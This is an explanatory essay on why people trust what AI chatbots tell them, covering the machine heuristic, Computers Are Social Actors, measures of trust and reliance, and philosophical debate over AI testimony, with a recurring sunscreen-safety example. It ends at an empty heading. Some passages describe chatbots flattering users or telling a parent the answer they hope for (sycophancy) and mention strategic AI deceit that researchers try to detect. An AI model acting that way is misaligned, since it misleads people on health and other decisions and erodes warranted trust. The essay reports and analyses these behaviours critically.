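# Objective machine or trusted partner: how people judge what AI tells them

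## Two reasons to believe what a machine says

People now ask AI chatbots about health, money and family. These programs reply in ordinary conversation using a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. Researchers in communication, psychology and computing have two main explanations for why users believe the replies. The first is the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which users assume that something is accurate, unbiased and secure because it is a machine. The second is that chatbots resemble people, so users respond to them much as they would to someone who seemed capable and well-meaning. This explanation relies on anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human.

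Suppose a parent finds bemotrizinol among the ingredients of a sunscreen and asks a chatbot whether it is safe. The chatbot says yes, and the parent believes it. The FDA, which regulates food and medicines in the US, would broadly agree. It considers the ingredient safe and effective for adults and for children from six months of age, and its order, which the Federal Register (2026) announced on June 10, allows concentrations of up to 6 percent. But the parent has not read the order. Perhaps the parent thinks a computer is impartial because it has nothing to gain from selling sunscreen. Or perhaps the chatbot seemed to understand the parent's worry and responded kindly.

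The belief is the same in both cases, but it goes wrong in different ways. A source with no agenda can still be out of date. A chatbot that draws only on text from before June 2026 may wrongly report that US rules do not permit bemotrizinol. A source can also leave out information without any motive to do so. In *ChatGPT-Generated Advice on Sun Protection and Skin Cancer Prevention*, Qeyam and Al-Rusan (2026), who are dermatologists, asked ChatGPT nine common questions in May 2025 and scored the answers against professional guidelines. The answers scored 5.0 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.1 for completeness. The answer on preventing skin cancer, for instance, lacked specific guidance on protecting children's skin.

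The premise may also be false, because the company behind a chatbot can have an interest in what it says even if the program has none. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, compare chatbots to skilled salespeople whose objectives are set by the organisation that deploys them, and point to OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. They argue this without data on how often the company's interests override the user's, but some users have raised the same concern. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026), a seven-person usability study of a shopping chatbot, one participant saw no "agenda or narrative" in the answers, while two others said a commercial version might steer them to more expensive products.

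Trusting a chatbot because it seems kind fails in other cases. Suppose the baby is four months old and the parent's message shows which answer they hope for. A model prone to sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering its user more than the case warrants) may give that answer, although the FDA's finding starts at six months. The warmth of the reply is not evidence about the age limit. Users also don't always notice that a chatbot is agreeing with them. People interviewed for *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) had used a chatbot for advice on political parties and took its recommendations at face value. The neutrality they saw in it was at least partly agreeableness. It had echoed their own opinions and never disagreed, which they noticed only after a reminder that it could be inaccurate.

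Users give both reasons, sometimes together. A participant in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or do not ask chatbots for health and relationship advice, preferred "an unbiased, non-judging chatbot" to a person who might be biased. "Unbiased" belongs to the machine heuristic. "Non-judging" could fit either reason, since a machine is unable to judge and a friend may be too kind to. Asking people for their reasons also has limits. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of chatbot warmth and fact-checking, only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining themselves, and four of those counted it against the chatbot. Warmth may have mattered little to the rest, or it may have influenced them without their noticing.

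### Testimony, labels and cues

Much of what we know comes from testimony, which we believe because someone told us. A pharmacist who tells the parent that bemotrizinol is safe is giving testimony. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, some philosophers think we should hold testimony to a higher standard than what we see for ourselves, because people can lie and objects cannot. Others reply that objects can also deceive us when a person has faked them. Someone who believes a chatbot because it has "no axe to grind" treats its answer like a thermometer reading, which may be wrong but cannot be a lie, while someone who believes it because "it was kind to me" treats its answer like the word of a well-meaning speaker. Whether an AI can give testimony at all is a separate dispute.

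A source label identifies who produced a message, such as "written by an AI" or "written by a doctor". Labels are the most explicit of the cues from which users form an impression of a system. Humanlike cues, such as a first name, a face, a voice, the word "I" or a sympathetic opening line, make the system resemble a person. Machine-like cues, such as a technical product name, a chip icon or terse factual wording, emphasise that it is a machine. Such cues can matter even when nothing else about a service changes. In an experiment that Penn State reported, people who trusted machines were more likely to give their credit card number to a computerised travel agent than to a human one.

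Liao and Sundar (2022) point out in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* that users never see a system's trustworthiness directly, only cues chosen by the designer. Users often respond to these cues with quick rules of thumb instead of checking carefully, so a cue can earn a system more or less trust than it deserves. But Metzger and Flanagin (2015), in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, cite growing evidence that rules of thumb can work as well as more laborious methods. A reader who used either shortcut to judge ChatGPT's May 2025 sunscreen answers, and so believed them, would have believed nothing that the two dermatologists marked as false.

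### Trust, credibility and advice-taking

Researchers need separate words for trusting a chatbot, believing its answer and acting on it, though in everyday speech the three are nearly the same thing.

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022; XAI is short for explainable AI) uses a definition of trust from the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See: the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The parent who feels able to count on the chatbot about the baby's health trusts it in this sense, whatever the parent then does. Since nobody can observe an attitude, researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Many also divide it into cognitive trust, which rests on judged competence, and affective trust, which rests on felt closeness or goodwill. A Chinese middle-school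 pupil in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) showed clear cognitive trust when describing being unsure of an answer, picking B and then hearing from the chatbot that it was D: "I'll definitely believe it." Another pupil would not go to a chatbot with real emotional difficulties.

Metzger and Flanagin define credibility as believability in the eyes of the receiver, so the same text can be credible to one reader and not to another. They also point out that a reader may judge Wikipedia as a whole, a single entry, or one of the contributors. Here, credibility means a reader's judgement of a particular message. *Measuring message credibility* (2016) measures this by asking readers how well the adjectives "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe a text. The parent might find the sunscreen answer credible because it cites the FDA's order and still not have much trust in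 chatbots.

Reliance is behaviour that follows from advice, such as putting the cream on the child. Where advice and answer are both numbers, researchers can measure advice-taking, the distance a person moves after hearing the advice, as a fraction called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If the parent first thinks sunscreen lasts four hours, reads in the chatbot's answer that it should be reapplied every two, and settles on three, the weight is (3 − 4) ÷ (2 − 4), or one half. A weight of zero would mean ignoring the advice, and one would mean adopting it fully.

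That fraction doesn't depend on whether the advice was good. Overreliance means following a system's advice when the advice is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers measure overreliance in different ways. Ten studies counted every wrong final answer that matched wrong advice. Another ten looked at people who disagreed with the advice at first, so the clear case of harm is someone who starts out right and switches to the system's wrong answer. A parent who already thought the cream was suitable for a four-month-old, and then read the same in the chatbot's answer, would count as overrelying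 under the first method but be left out of the second.

Confusing these measures has led to muddled conclusions. Scharowski and colleagues describe two experiments from 2019 on whether explaining an algorithm's output makes people trust it more. One measured trust as the share of the machine's predictions that people followed, and found that explanations raised it. The other used a survey scale and found no effect. These results need not conflict. In an older experiment that Scharowski and colleagues also cite, participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

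People's attitudes and behaviour are linked, but only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed its recommendations, which accounts for about 18 percent of the variation between them. People who reported relying on it less made more use of the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

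Some people say they use AI heavily but trust it little. A student interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) knew that AI makes mistakes, yet admitted to using it more than was wise because "I can check it privately without anyone judging me". This suggests that people can rely on AI without much trust because it is convenient and spares them embarrassment. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that records of real conversations preserve what users type next but reveal little about their private beliefs and later decisions. Such records therefore do not settle why people rely on AI.

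### Both cues in one system

With older machines, the two reasons were fairly separate. Gulati and Oliver contrast chatbots with factory automation, where operators learn a system's limits through training, watch its performance over time and seldom think of it as a social being. A human adviser, however, offers sympathy but does not claim a machine's impartiality.

A present-day chatbot presents itself as both a machine and a companion. Its users know that it is software, and its name and the company's notices remind them. Yet it writes "I", asks follow-up questions and expresses concern. Ibrahim and colleagues add that language models imitate experts, with citations, orderly structure and a confident tone, and that they use the same fluent style for invented material as for facts. A single reply to a parent can combine the two roles, as in "Under the FDA's June 2026 order, yes. I know how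 worrying these things are with a little one." The first sentence encourages the parent to trust the chatbot as an objective machine, and the second as a considerate companion.

This makes ordinary findings about chatbots hard to interpret. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which people made numerical estimates with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with a verbal explanation or when they could ask for one. An explanation might persuade because it looks like a machine showing its calculation, or because explaining oneself is what a helpful colleague does. The plain chat window is also ambiguous. Gulati and Oliver suggest that users confide more readily in a text box because it has no face. If so, removing a humanlike cue could increase a rather personal kind of trust.

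### How an experiment isolates one cue

Researchers use randomised experiments to find out what effect a single cue has. For example, they show all participants the same answer about sunscreen, labelled "written by an AI" for a randomly chosen half and "written by a doctor" for the rest. Random assignment spreads sceptics, enthusiasts and parents of small children across both groups, so apart from the label, the groups should differ only by chance. If one group trusts the answer more, by a margin larger than chance would normally produce, the label caused the difference.

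Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, applied this method to two cues at once. They gave 285 US adults the same financial recommendation in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online community, and independently varied whether the label above it was correct, missing or false. Participants separately rated the message, the source's knowledge, their trust and their willingness to follow the advice, though this last rating measures intention rather than behaviour.

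It is easy to change the label on a piece of advice, but difficult to change how the advice sounds without changing some of what it contains. When Kapadia and colleagues had three independent readers check the texts, the readers found possibly important extra information in five of the eight sets, mostly in the online-community versions, whose style included personal anecdotes. Any attempt to make a chatbot warmer has the same problem, because adding a sympathetic sentence also adds content.

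Experimenters usually want to know why a cue worked, so they measure a mediator, an intermediate step through which the effect may pass. On the machine-heuristic account, the label "written by an AI" should make an answer seem more objective, which should then raise trust. Suppose, with invented figures, that the label raises trust by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale and perceived objectivity by 0.5 points. Suppose also that, among people who saw the same label, each further point of perceived objectivity goes with 0.4 points more trust. The path through objectivity then accounts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points of the increase in trust, and the remaining 0.1 does not pass through perceived objectivity.

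The second link in this reasoning is weak because participants were randomly assigned to see the label, but not to find the answer objective. People who already trust AI may also rate it as more objective, so the two ratings could rise together without one causing the other. Kapadia and colleagues therefore treat their own chain of ratings as an association, not as proof of cause. In their data, the style, the label, the type of decision and familiarity with the scenario together explained between 9.8 and 14.8 percent of the variation in the final judgements. Adding the participants' other ratings raised the figure for willingness to follow the advice to 82.9 percent. Some of that increase surely comes from the same person answering ten similar questions about the same text in one sitting. A stronger test would manipulate perceived objectivity directly, for instance by giving a random half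 of the participants evidence that the system is biased, and then check whether the label still raises trust.

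## How each cue is supposed to work

The machine heuristic comes from the work of S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State. In *The MAIN Model* (2008), he wanted to explain how young people decide what to believe online when there is far too much to check. He argued that they often judge a message by the technology that delivers it as well as by the message itself. MAIN stands for modality (text, sound or pictures), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability.

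Each of these features produces cues. A cue can bring to mind a heuristic, a rule of thumb the person already knows, which they then use to judge quality and so credibility. For instance, an invitation to chat with a customer-service agent may remind a visitor of the rule that responsive companies give good service, and the visitor then thinks better of the site's information. Liao and Sundar count 29 heuristics in the model.

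The machine heuristic is one of the heuristics that agency cues can trigger. Sundar proposed it to explain an experiment in which he and Clifford Nass showed people identical online news stories but varied who had supposedly chosen them. Readers rated the stories higher when they thought a computer had chosen them than when they thought news editors had. Sundar suggested that this was probably because people assume a machine has no ideology. The ratings alone cannot confirm this. Readers liked the stories best when they thought other users had chosen them, so they may just have had a low opinion of editors.

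According to Sundar, a cue has this effect only when three conditions hold. In the sunscreen example, the parent has to notice that the answer comes from a program, the belief that machines are impartial has to come readily to mind, and that belief has to seem relevant to a question about skin cream. The parent may then accept the answer at once, or read it carefully but with a favourable bias, for example by giving a vague sentence about infants the benefit of the doubt. People are often unaware of using the rule and just say that the answer seems credible.

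In *When the source is a bot*, an interview study, a dozen participants relied on the machine heuristic when they used Microsoft's Bing-Chat, but none did when they searched Google. One of them said, "This technology knows everything. What do I know compared to it?" The researchers define the heuristic as a belief that machines are more objective than people, but this remark is about how much the machine knows, and a knowledgeable source can still be biased.

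### Measuring the belief

Early questionnaires also mixed different beliefs. *Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022), a study of video recommendations, used three statements from earlier research: that machines are more objective than humans, that they make better ethical decisions, and that their decisions do not harm others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to a set of items go together, was 0.56, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The low figure is unsurprising, since someone can think machines are more objective than humans without thinking they make better ethical decisions.

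Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a better scale from three surveys. They wrote items based on a formal definition and an open-ended survey of 270 people. They gave the items to 448 others to see which ones each person tended to answer in similar ways, and checked the resulting pattern with another 411. The final scale uses seven items to measure how strongly a person holds the machine heuristic. The surveys also produced six sets of labels that people apply to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

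Yang and Sundar treat these labels as formative indicators, which means that the labels together form the belief rather than result from it, and can vary separately. One person may rely on a chatbot because machines seem expert, and another because machines seem fair. Both could get the same score on the seven items, but evidence of bias should worry only the second.

A scale like this can also overlap with what it is meant to explain. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* adapted seven machine-heuristic items for its experiment. One reads, "I trust AI more than humans when discussing my beliefs." People who agree with it will naturally report more trust in an AI, so a correlation between the two answers would reveal little about why they trust it.

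### When the belief counts against the machine

Machines also have a reputation for being rigid. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) distinguish a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from a negative one, the belief that they cannot make nuanced subjective judgements. In an example from dementia care in *A Conceptual Framework for User Trust in AI Biosensors*, carers often mistrusted an app's pain score until a clinician showed them that it matched the patient's visible discomfort. They may have trusted the app's arithmetic but doubted that a program could recognise pain.

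The subject of the question affects which version people apply. According to research reviewed in *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, people rate the competence of AI recommenders, relative to human ones, higher for practical choices than for choices about pleasure. They prefer a human for moral and subjective matters because they think machines lack a mind and emotions. The parent might therefore trust a chatbot on the permitted concentration of bemotrizinol but not on whether to overrule a worried grandmother.

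Molina and Sundar wanted to know who applies which version. Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence* describes their experiment, in which 676 Americans thought they were helping to test a system for moderating social media. Each participant saw a post that the system had or had not flagged as hate speech or suicidal ideation, and was told that an AI, a human or both had made the decision. People who distrusted other humans trusted the AI's decisions more, as did political conservatives. Experienced users of technology trusted them less, because they doubted that a machine could detect nuances in language.

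The researchers measured these differences between people rather than assigning them, so something else about distrustful people may explain their preference. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) found the same pattern in a study of only 55 students. Those with less trust in people were more likely to choose AI for guidance.

In a much larger survey of 6,643 people in ten European countries, Araujo, Brosius and colleagues found that people with more trust in institutions were more positive about AI that recommends news or moderates content. But those with more trust in the media were more negative. Perhaps people's views depend on whether they distrust the particular humans the machine would replace. Someone who distrusts editors has a reason to welcome an automated one, but someone who distrusts the authorities may expect them to control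 the machine too.

### Computers as social actors

Sundar's model also covers the second reason for trusting a chatbot, through a social presence heuristic that applies when using a system feels like dealing with someone. He suggests that this heuristic may "toggle" with the machine heuristic. He expected a humanlike appearance to make a system seem less objective but to help with emotional subjects. In the rival account, people respond socially to every machine that seems social unless they make an effort not to, so they need no special rule for such machines.

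In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) based this account on 35 studies that took findings about how people treat each other and replaced one of the people with a computer or a screen. People kept following the same social rules. Reeves and Nass argue that for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain had no need to evolve a way to tell the difference. People can remind themselves that a computer is only a machine, but this takes effort and they don't keep it up for long.

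The part of this work that deals with computers became known as Computers Are Social Actors, or CASA. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) describes the behaviour as mindless, meaning people apply social rules without considering whether they fit. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) reviews some of the evidence. People rated a computer more favourably when the experimenters called it their teammate. They thought a machine with a female voice knew more about love and relationships and one with a male voice knew more about computers. They also preferred computers that flattered them.

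Reeves and Nass deny that this is anthropomorphism, which they define as a mistaken belief that an object is human. Their participants knew that computers have no feelings and usually denied treating them socially. Under the broader definition of anthropomorphism as attributing human traits, a user may briefly attribute such traits to a computer without believing, on reflection, that it has them. Either way, CASA predicts that users will say no when asked whether they think of a chatbot as a person, so researchers have to test the theory by looking for social behaviour instead.

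Gambino and colleagues explain that CASA applies only to machines that have enough social cues and seem to be the source of a message, not just a channel for it. They doubt that a stapler with googly eyes would qualify, but no one has established how many cues are enough. A chatbot that writes "I" and answers questions clearly meets both conditions.

### Does the effect still occur?

People tend to be less critical of someone's work when talking to that person than to someone else. In the best-known CASA experiment, published in 1994, Nass and colleagues tested whether people show a computer the same courtesy. Stanford students worked with a computer tutor that showed them 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test and then praised its own teaching. Ten students rated the tutor on the same computer, and ten on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer were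 kinder, giving an average rating of 5.6 compared with 4.5. The tutor had few social cues and called itself "this computer" instead of "I".

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with the original scripts and 132 participants in the Netherlands. This time the average was 5.7 on both computers. Heyselaar concludes that people may treat a technology socially only while it is new. In 1994 few people had had a computer praise or tutor them, whereas desktop computers are ordinary today.

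Another possible explanation is that the large difference in the original study was partly luck, since it came from only 20 people. Heyselaar also points out that people now tend to assume all computers are connected, so participants may have been polite on both machines in case their ratings reached the tutor. Both new averages are close to the polite score from 1994, which fits this idea, though ratings from two countries almost 30 years apart are hard to compare.

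Earlier research had also produced mixed results. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people responded less socially to a computer interviewer than to one they believed was human. Gambino and colleagues suggest two reasons for such findings. Participants may have stopped to think, realised they were dealing with a machine and treated it like one. Or they may have developed habits specific to machines, called human-media scripts, which they now follow without thinking. Someone who asks a voice assistant for the weather and walks off without thanking it may be acting out of habit rather than deliberate thought or rudeness.

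This revision explains more of the results but makes the theory harder to test, because almost any unreflective behaviour could count as following one kind of script or the other. To be useful, the theory has to specify in advance which script people will follow. For example, experience should lead regular chatbot users to treat chatbots less like people than beginners do.

A chatbot is also very different from the 1994 tutor. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts Heyselaar's result but expects CASA to hold for chatbots, because they have more advanced social cues and are still an emerging technology. If the cues produce the effect, it should last as long as chatbots sound human, but if novelty produces it, it should fade as people get used to chatbots. Social cues may also affect how people judge things other than the program that displays them. In *CASA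 renovations*, Ratan, Jang and colleagues (2025) found that social cues in a rental app led people to think better of the e-scooter they were renting.

### Two ways of seeming to have a mind

"Humanlike" is imprecise because people judge minds on at least two kinds of capacity. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 2,000 people to compare pairs of characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God, on abilities such as feeling pain or making plans. The answers fell along two dimensions: experience, the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear and joy, and agency, the capacity to think, plan and control oneself. People rated the baby high in experience and low in agency, while they gave the robot some agency and almost no experience. Research on AI often treats agency as perceived intelligence.

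This helps explain why making a chatbot more humanlike can raise trust in one case and lower it in another. If the parent's chatbot asks a sensible follow-up question about the baby's age, it may seem more intelligent, and so more reliable on facts. If it says that it worries about babies too, it may seem to have feelings. That might increase affective trust, but it could also make the chatbot seem less impartial than a machine, because a source with feelings could have favourites or want to please. The parent may also think the claim is false and trust the chatbot less for making it. Some researchers who study advice-taking therefore ask separately how intelligent an AI seems and how capable of feeling it seems.

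Agency also has a drawback, because a source that can form intentions can mislead on purpose. One statement about agency in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* is "The AI could have chosen not to respond in this way." Someone who agrees with this statement may think the chatbot is clever, but can no longer treat its answer like a thermometer reading, which involves no choice.

### Does the cue create the belief?

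In *Minding the Source* (2024), communication researcher Eun-Ju Lee points out that it is unclear whether the machine heuristic is a mediator or a moderator. If it is a mediator, the label itself makes people see the answer as objective, so a company could create trust with a label. If it is a moderator, the label only affects people who already believed that machines are objective, so a company could only draw on a belief that some of its customers already have.

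The two readings predict different results when researchers label the same sunscreen answer as an AI's or a doctor's. If the heuristic is a mediator, people who see the AI label should score higher on it afterwards, and this increase should account for at least part of the label's effect on trust. If it is a moderator, the researchers should measure it well before the experiment, and the label's effect should depend on the score:

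effect of the AI label on trust = b + d × earlier heuristic score

The researchers estimate b and d from the data, and the moderator reading requires d to be positive. With invented values of −0.6 for b and 0.2 for d, the label would make no difference to someone who scored 3 out of 7, but would raise trust by 0.6 points for someone who scored 6.

In *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning*, Wischnewski and Krämer found that, among 477 people, those who saw AI as objective and unbiased also trusted it more. This correlation doesn't show whether the label gave them that view or they had held it for years.

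Recent experiments have treated the heuristic both ways. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 US adults a fact-check by an AI or a human. Participants' trust depended on how strongly the interface triggered the positive heuristic, which fits the view that the heuristic is a mediator. In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) also designed their experiment to test whether the source of a fact-check changes the heuristic.

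The moderator reading has support too. The credit card experiment fits it, because the effect appeared among people who trusted machines. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a tweet from a human journalist or an AI news bot. The source made no significant difference overall, but it did among people who scored high on the heuristic. They had not planned this analysis, so the result needs repeating. Across the whole sample, higher scorers also thought the source more credible, although half of the design involved a human journalist. A belief about machines should not make a human more credible, so the scale may partly measure a general readiness to believe.

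Both readings could be right if researchers are using one name for two things. Sundar's model includes both a rule stored in memory and the moment when a cue brings it to mind. A label could activate the rule, but only in people who already have it. The most direct test would again be to change the belief itself in randomly chosen people. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* took a similar approach to a related question. People judged how confident humans and AI systems were when both performed identically, and an experiment then tested whether prior beliefs about ability affected those judgements.

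### Where the predictions differ

In an interview with a Taiwanese journal, *對話頂尖學者* (2025), Lee also points out that the two accounts contradict each other. She notes that people rely on heuristics most when they are not thinking hard, so the machine heuristic should make them treat humans and machines most differently when they are mindless. But that is when CASA predicts people will treat the two alike. She proposes that the response depends on how mindful people are of the source. A parent who has just read the notice "AI can make mistakes" might judge the chatbot's answer by beliefs about machines, then ten messages later respond to the chatbot as if it were a person.

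Errors and flattery also help to tell the accounts apart. Some people expect automation to be almost perfect, which psychologists call the perfect-automation schema. For them, a single obvious error contradicts their reason for trusting the machine, whereas most people expect other people to make mistakes. Flattery is harder to interpret because both accounts can predict that it will work. Praise from a supposedly impartial machine may seem accurate, and praise from a social partner is pleasant. The predictions differ once the user realises that the chatbot praises everyone.

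| What the user sees | Machine heuristic | Computers Are Social Actors |
|---|---|---|
| The label "written by an AI" | More trust on factual questions, less on moral or emotional ones | Little change, as long as the reply still seems social |
| A warm tone | Less perceived objectivity, so less trust in facts | More trust, as with a kind person |
| An obvious error | A sharp loss of trust | A milder loss, as with a person who makes a mistake |
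| A flattering answer | More trust if it seems impartial, less once the user sees it as flattery | More liking and trust, even if the user knows the praise is automatic |

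## Whether an AI's answer is testimony or an instrument reading

Philosophers ask whether a chatbot is more like an instrument or a person giving testimony, because that affects whether a belief based on its answers is justified. This distinction parallels the two reasons for believing a chatbot.

Edward Craig distinguished sources of information from informants in 1990, and Miranda Fricker developed the distinction in 2007. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, explains that a thermometer is a mere source of information, which we check for calibration but not for honesty. An informant is someone who tells us things, so we ask whether they are sincere and whether they are in a position to know. We can also challenge informants, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive.

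Whether the answer is testimony or an instrument reading may determine how much the parent needs to know before believing it. Reductionists, according to *The value of testimonial-based beliefs in the face of AI-generated quasi-testimony* (2024), think a hearer needs independent reasons to consider a speaker reliable. Non-reductionists think we may believe people unless we have reason to doubt them. But we always need positive reasons to rely on a watch, as Ganapini (2021) notes in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots (Research Summary)*. For a non-reductionist, the parent could therefore believe the chatbot without checking its reliability only if its answer is testimony. The label matters less for a reductionist, because the parent needs evidence either way.

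### Why an AI might be unable to testify

In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) identifies three standard reasons for denying that machines can testify: they lack intentions, nobody can hold them responsible, and they are not proper objects of trust.

On many accounts, testifying means intending to tell someone something. Elizabeth Fricker therefore calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony". In her talk *Real and Fake Testimony*, Fricker (2023) applied the term to Siri and ChatGPT, which imitate an act of communication without performing one. Freiman replies that some testimony has no intended audience, such as Sylvia Plath's diaries, which were published after her death. The example gives only weak support for counting a chatbot's output as testimony, because Plath presumably meant what she wrote, even if she may not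 have meant to tell us anything, and Freiman agrees that a chatbot has no intentions at all.

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) makes a more demanding argument, based on responsibility. It starts from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting a claim means committing oneself to defend it with reasons and act accordingly. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but has no idea that this is a reason to leave, and so has not really made the claim. Only someone we can hold responsible can take on such a commitment. Sparrow and Flenady argue that we cannot hold a machine responsible, so it cannot assert anything and therefore cannot testify.

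They also conclude that a machine's output can justify a belief only if someone accepts responsibility for it. This is harder to accept, because a tree's rings are a good reason to believe that it is 80 years old, although nobody is responsible for them. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that whoever counts the rings takes responsibility for the conclusion. But if that is enough, a parent who uses a chatbot's answer can be justified in believing it simply by accepting responsibility for using it, even though the parent may be the person least able to check it.

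The argument about trust depends on a distinction Annette Baier drew in 1986. Someone we trust can betray us, whereas something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. Karen Jones concluded that we cannot adopt an attitude of trust towards machinery. On this view, a chatbot that gives the parent a wrong answer has failed like a broken thermometer, and only the people behind it could have betrayed anyone. Psychologists who measure trust in chatbots usually mean something broader by the word, so their reports that users trust a program need not contradict Jones.

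### Freiman's new category

Freiman accepts that chatbots lack all three human characteristics, but thinks they fit neither existing category. Philosophical accounts of instruments deal with signs such as the needle on a fuel gauge, while a chatbot produces sentences. Accounts of testimony deal with sentences, but assume a human speaker. In 2023 Freiman proposed a third category, technology-based beliefs, for what people learn from a non-human source that uses natural language.

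The later concept of "AI-testimony" has three conditions:

- The output states a proposition, or lets the user infer one.
- An AI generated it, and an algorithm delivered it without direct human involvement.
- The user experiences it as similar to testimony from a human.

A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads fails the second condition, because someone recorded the instruction in advance. A phone that reads out a text message from Freiman's brother also fails, because the brother wrote the message. A virtual assistant that looks up the number of vaccine doses and puts it into a sentence meets the condition.

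The third condition is a matter of degree, and it makes humanlike design part of the definition of AI-testimony. A robot that speaks calmly face to face meets the condition more fully than a text chat does. A friendly paragraph about bemotrizinol would also be a clearer case of AI-testimony than a table of the same facts, though it would be no more likely to be true.

Critics doubt that the new terms achieve much. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, objects that Freiman's 2023 proposal did not explain when a technology-based belief is justified. Bell (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI-testimony in a master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, and adds a counterexample in which a student asks several language models for an essay, chooses one of the essays and hands it in. The professor realises that an AI wrote it but still learns something about Soviet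 media. This seems to be AI-testimony, but Freiman's definition may exclude it because the student chose the essay.

### Could deception make a machine a testifier?

In *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, Billy Wheeler (2020) argues that some machines can already testify. Wheeler starts from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Thermometers and honest neighbours can both pass this test, so reliability cannot be what separates instruments from testifiers. Wheeler proposes that only testifiers can deceive, and that this is the difference. Engineers can design robots to deceive, so on this view some robots are testifiers. In *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, Weng Hong (2026) also uses an argument from deception, and concludes that there is no need for a separate notion of "quasi-testimony".

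But designing a machine to mislead people does not obviously make it a deceiver. If a grocer rigs a scale, the grocer is the one deceiving the customers. Wheeler needs cases in which the machine itself selects what to hide and from whom. Iizuka doubted that the ChatGPT of the time could do this. More recent systems may be better candidates. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes strategic deceit as a failure that researchers are trying to detect and prevent. Even so, the criterion has the odd result that an AI that had lost all capacity to deceive would no longer count as a testifier, although its users would have more reason to believe it.

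### Taking an answer at face value

Iizuka classifies beliefs by how the user forms them, setting aside what chatbots are. Someone who takes an answer at face value regards the chatbot as a testifier. Someone who infers something else from the answer regards the chatbot as an instrument. Iizuka keeps a clock at home ten minutes fast, and when it shows 1:55 concludes that the time is 1:45. The clock is always wrong but stable, meaning that its errors follow a constant pattern. ChatGPT can be useful in the same way. When translating philosophy into Japanese, it often rendered the technical term "defeat" with a word for losing. A user who knows this pattern can substitute the correct word.

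We can also treat a person's words as an instrument reading. The investor Joseph Kennedy supposedly heard a shoeshine boy recommend buying stocks, took this as a sign that prices would soon fall, and sold. Iizuka thinks it can be disrespectful to use a person's words as a mere indicator, but sees no such problem with current AI. Users can also ask a chatbot the same question many times and tell each other about its quirks.

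This classification doesn't match the two reasons people give for trusting chatbots. A parent who relies on the machine heuristic believes the sunscreen answer as written, so Iizuka would say that this parent, like the one who finds the chatbot kind, regards it as a testifier. Someone using it as an instrument would want to know how this particular chatbot goes wrong, for instance whether its information stops before June 2026. A parent using the machine heuristic relies instead on a general belief about machines.

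Taking answers at face value can still work if users are good at spotting false ones. Iizuka illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose that a is the proportion of the chatbot's statements that are true. The user correctly tells whether a statement is true or false with probability b, and believes only those that seem true. The proportion of the user's resulting beliefs that are true is then:

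ab ÷ (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.9, about 93 percent of the beliefs are true. But if the user can only guess, b is 0.5 and 60 percent of the beliefs are true, no better than the chatbot itself. A parent who knows little about skin chemistry may be close to guessing. Iizuka also worries that users who unconsciously treat a chatbot as a person will look for human signs of error, which it may not give. If that reduced b from 0.9 to 0.6, the share of true beliefs would fall to 69 percent.

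### Make-believe and models

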